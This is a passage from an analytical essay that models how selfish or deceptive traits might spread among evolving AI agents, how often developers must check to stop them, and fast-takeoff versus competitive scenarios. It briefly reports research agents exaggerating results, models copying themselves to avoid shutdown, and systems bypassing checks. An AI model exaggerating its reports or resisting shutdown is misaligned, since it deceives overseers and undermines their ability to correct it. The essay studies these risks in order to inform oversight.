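Releases could become more frequent. Segreto finds that the gap between them roughly halves each year. If each developer's gap kept halving, the seven years in the table would shrink to about three. By the third year, every developer would be releasing a flagship every two weeks, which is hard to imagine unless most releases were minor revisions.

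### How often developers check

Whether a trait spreads at all depends partly on how often developers correct it. The next table shows how many generations a trait takes to go from 1% to half of systems when developers correct a fixed share of the successors that carry it.

| Advantage | None corrected | 2% corrected | 5% corrected | 20% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | Declines | Declines | Declines |
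| 10% | 48 | 66 | Levels off at 45% | Declines |
| 50% | 11 | 12 | 14 | Levels off at 40% |

A trait with a small advantage is easy to stop. If developers correct even 2% of its carriers each generation, a 1% advantage isn't enough for it to spread, however short the generations are. A trait with a 50% advantage is much harder to stop, because developers would have to correct more than a third of its carriers each generation to eliminate it.

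These rates are per generation, but developers check for selfish traits every so many days or weeks. Suppose an agent's owner revises it daily and a rare selfish trait gives a 10% advantage. Developers who check every day need to repair only 9% of the carriers each time to stop the trait from spreading. If they check weekly, the trait nearly doubles its share between checks, and they need to repair 49%. They need to repair 94% if they check monthly, and 99.5% if they check only when a new model comes out, every 55 days.

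If the systems went through a thousand generations an hour, people would have to catch practically every copy, even if they checked hourly. Only an automatic check every time a system is copied could keep up, and the systems would have to be unable to bypass it.

Shorter generations speed up domestication as much as they speed up the spread of selfishness. If retraining puts deceptive systems at a disadvantage, as Boudry thinks it does, and they leave 10% fewer successors than honest ones, their share will fall from half to 1% in 44 generations. That takes over six years at one generation every 55 days, but only six weeks at one a day. The first thing to find out about a trait is therefore whether systems that have it leave more or fewer successors after correction.

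### One leader or many competitors

Fears about self-improving AI often combine two scenarios that don't fit together well. In one, a single system improves so fast that it leaves all the others behind. In the other, many systems compete and selection gradually favours the selfish ones.

Suppose ten equally common systems compete. Nine of them leave 1.1 successors per generation and the tenth leaves 2. After about 11 generations, 99% of all running systems descend from the tenth. Selection then slows, because by Fisher's theorem its speed depends on how much systems vary in fitness. That variation is now about 25 times smaller than when the tenth system's descendants made up half the population.

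The winner's traits are now nearly universal, including traits that never helped it. If 5% of systems were selfish and selfishness had nothing to do with capability, the winner had a 5% chance of being selfish. Competition has turned a small share of selfish systems into a small chance that nearly all systems are selfish, without favouring selfishness. Boudry and Friederich likewise argue that if one system improves itself to superintelligence before people can adapt, blind selection for selfishness isn't the main worry.

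Hendrycks assumes there will be many AI systems. He expects agents to "progressively proliferate" and become better at particular tasks, and he thinks it less reasonable to expect one agent to go suddenly from incompetent to capable of everything. He points out that many agents can work in parallel and that a varied group often makes better decisions than a single expert.

This makes selection more plausible but slower, at least initially. In Hendrycks's story, people check AI systems carefully at first and stop only after the systems have needed no correction for "months or years". Thousands of modifications an hour come later, once AI systems are running the development of new ones. People would therefore have years to choose among systems and keep checks in place. The difficulty would be maintaining those checks while nothing seemed to be going wrong.

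Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only in a very fast takeoff, where a rogue system with a slight advantage in attack improved itself so quickly that it won permanently before anyone could respond. He considers this very implausible. Combined with his and Friederich's point about fast takeoffs, this suggests that an evolutionary catastrophe is unlikely, because defenders can adapt to slow change, and selection isn't what makes a system dangerous if it improves fast enough to beat them.

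This reasoning has a gap, because a slow period can come before a fast one. Suppose selection among many systems raises the share of selfish ones from 5% to 40% over several years, and then one system improves rapidly and pulls ahead. The chance that the leader is selfish has risen from 5% to 40%, even if selection plays no part in its rapid improvement.

A fast takeoff may not be necessary. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects that a system that replicates efficiently will "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive. This argument is weaker, because it depends on people failing to contain the system for a long time, and Boudry expects defenders to use that time well.

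### Many variants inside one company

Selection can also happen among the agents of a single leading company. Harris's model fits this case well, because all its programs descend from one original program and it doesn't require rival companies.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 research agents on the same model but with different instructions, and ten of them exaggerate their results. Their reports look better, so each day staff copy their instructions 10% more often than the other agents' instructions. If the company examines its agents closely only when it releases a new model, every 55 days, about two-thirds of the agents will be exaggerating by the first examination. Some of the exaggerated reports may also have gone into the new model's training data.

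In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler's reasons to doubt that such agents could evolve interests of their own. A single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear, with "no persistent, unified entity" among them. Drexler also points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

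An agent that exists for ten minutes gains nothing by avoiding shutdown afterwards, but its instructions can outlast it. In the arithmetic market, the agents' instructions evolved even though the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Drexler's point is therefore a good reason to doubt that such agents would evolve a lasting wish to survive, but it hardly counts against a bad instruction spreading among them.

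Unlike a market, a company controls every copy, so once it discovers the exaggeration it can correct all 1,000 agents in an afternoon. But outsiders may see none of this. Someone who counted only public releases would see one generation when the company had gone through 55.

### Thousands of generations, or tens

Boudry argues that a drive for dominance must be "either programmed directly, or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection". In his later essay, he writes that evolution in the wild might produce systems with drives of their own after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". He does not derive either number, and the second is about a thousand times the first.

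| Number of generations | One every 55 days | One a day | A thousand an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 years | 7 weeks | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 150 years | 2.7 years | 1 hour |
| 1 million | 150,000 years | 2,700 years | 6 weeks |

With either of Boudry's numbers, the danger is far in the future if AI systems evolve only through new flagship models, but not if they evolve at the speed Hendrycks imagines. Boudry's case for being relaxed about timing therefore depends mostly on people preventing fast, unsupervised copying, which he also wants them to do.

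His figure of thousands of generations is compatible with the 48 generations from the odds formula, because the formula describes the spread of a trait that already exists. A drive for dominance might need many changes, each building on the one before. If it took twenty changes, and each gave a 10% advantage and had to reach half the population before the next appeared, the process would take about 960 generations.

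Directed changes could greatly shorten this. A person or an AI system that understood what it was building could make several of the twenty changes at once, and merging could combine changes from different lineages. Boudry's figure of thousands applies to blind selection, and most variation among AI agents isn't blind.

The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how fast a trait can spread. In runs where agents paid for tokens, the most successful family grew from one of the twenty founders to an average of 93% of the population in 25 rounds. In the control runs, where chance alone determined which families grew, the leading family reached 32%. A family with a steady 10% advantage would take 58 generations to grow from 5% to 93%, but selection here was so strong that replacing the population two or three times was enough.

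The trait was also a very simple habit that one line of instruction could switch on. An agent's willingness to exaggerate or flatter may be just as easy to switch on. Perhaps some self-protective behaviour is too, since a few models copied themselves in tests after receiving a short instruction to avoid being killed.

Boudry would say that following such a prompt is different from having a lasting drive, and no experiment has produced a lasting drive by selection. Tens of generations is therefore a reasonable estimate for the spread of habits that models can already display, but nobody has evidence on whether a lasting drive would need tens, thousands or millions of generations to become dominant.

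### How confident anyone can be about timing

Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that people should state any view on timescales with "restrained confidence", because AI development isn't transparent and because self-accelerating feedback can make a system change suddenly after a long period of little apparent change.

Both reasons count against their own predictions as much as against Boudry's. In their institute's announcement, Steels calls it inevitable that AI development will "eventually, and probably soon" tap into the power of evolution. In their reply, they also present it as alarming that they and Hendrycks have "converging 'intuition'" about the need for immediate regulation, but agreement among experts who start from similar evolutionary reasoning is weak evidence about timing.

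However, they want people to act before the risk is "conspicuously imminent", so their case for precaution doesn't depend on the danger being close. The arithmetic supports this, at least for agents that change daily, because a trait that will have spread to half of the agents after 48 days is still in fewer than 10% of them after 24.

How much precaution this justifies depends on how much effort the measures take and what benefits they forfeit. The Rio Declaration's version of the principle, quoted by Müller and colleagues, says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Recording which agent descended from which takes little effort, as does checking agents weekly instead of every two months. Such measures make sense even if selfish traits turn out to spread slowly. Stopping all research on self-improving AI would sacrifice far more, so Boudry's warning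 that caution can forfeit benefits applies more strongly there.

### Signs that would change the estimate

Rana and Singh list five properties that show whether an AI system can evolve. To estimate how fast a selfish trait would spread, researchers would also need to track the quantities in the calculation. The table lists observations that should raise or lower a reasonable estimate.

| What to watch | Selfish traits could spread sooner if | They would probably spread later if |
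|---|---|---|
| Length of a generation | Agents put their own revisions into use without review, or obtain computing power for their own copies | Every revision still has to wait for a test or a person |
| Advantage | Deceptive variants keep more users, or get copied more, than similar honest ones | Customers drop deceptive agents once they find out |
| Correction | The same fault keeps returning after repairs | Faults become rarer in ordinary use over several releases |
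| Inheritance | A habit survives when developers replace the underlying model | Habits disappear with each new model |
| Complexity of the trait | An experiment breeds agents that resist replacement even where resisting brings no benefit | Long experiments with strong selection change only simple habits |
| Population | One company runs thousands of variants and copies the best automatically | Developers run identical copies and revise them all together |

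Evidence that deceptive variants were spreading despite correction would change the estimate a great deal. So would the discovery of AI systems that were paying for their own computers and passing on changes to their copies, because the bottom row of the first table would then describe something real. Another rise in benchmark scores or another model that lies in a test would hardly change the estimate, because neither shows that a trait is spreading.

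Developers already have the data for one of the most useful measurements, the number of times an agent changes between careful checks. If an agent changes once between checks, developers can miss most carriers of a trait with a 10% advantage and still keep it from spreading, but if the agent changes thirty times, they can miss at most about 6%.
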